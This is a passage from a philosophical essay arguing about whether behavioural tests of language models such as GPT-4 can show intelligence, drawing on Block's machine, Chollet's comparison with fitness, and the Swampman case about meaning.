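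However, this distinction creates a problem for the argument against black-box studies. If behaviour is a good way to detect intelligence, then the Microsoft researchers who tested GPT-4 had some evidence of intelligence, and the argument fails. To keep it, the defender has to say that behaviour is a reliable sign of intelligence only in humans and other animals, much as a test for a disease might give false results in another species. That is possible, but it needs support, and Block's machine provides little because nobody could build it and language models don't work that way.

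The comparison with acid also assumes that intelligence has a single hidden nature. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well tend to do well at swimming and sit-ups, so we can measure fitness and make predictions from it. But nobody expects to find one internal state that constitutes fitness, because it depends on the heart, lungs, muscles and much else, in different proportions in different people. If intelligence is like fitness, there may be nothing further to define once we have a good set of tests and an explanation of each ability. Coelho Mollo's account is compatible with either possibility. To favour the comparison with acid, the defender needs more than the distinction between detecting and defining. They would have to show that systems which behave intelligently share meaningful states and that those states explain their behaviour.

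Even if intelligence has a hidden nature, it might not be meaning. Chollet's measure excludes Block's machine because the machine doesn't learn. To show that meaning matters in its own right, the defender needs two systems that behave, learn and work in the same way but differ in whether their states mean anything. Davidson and Swampman are such a pair if meaning depends on history. As soon as the lightning creates him, Swampman could learn a new card game as quickly as Davidson would have and discuss it just as well. The alternatives in this section would all count him as intelligent, and so would most people. A defender can avoid conflict with this judgement by adopting a theory on which Swampman's states have meaning from the start, such as one based on structural correspondence alone. But Dretske's explanation of how meaning affects behaviour relies on a history of learning, so this defender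 would need another way to meet the second condition.
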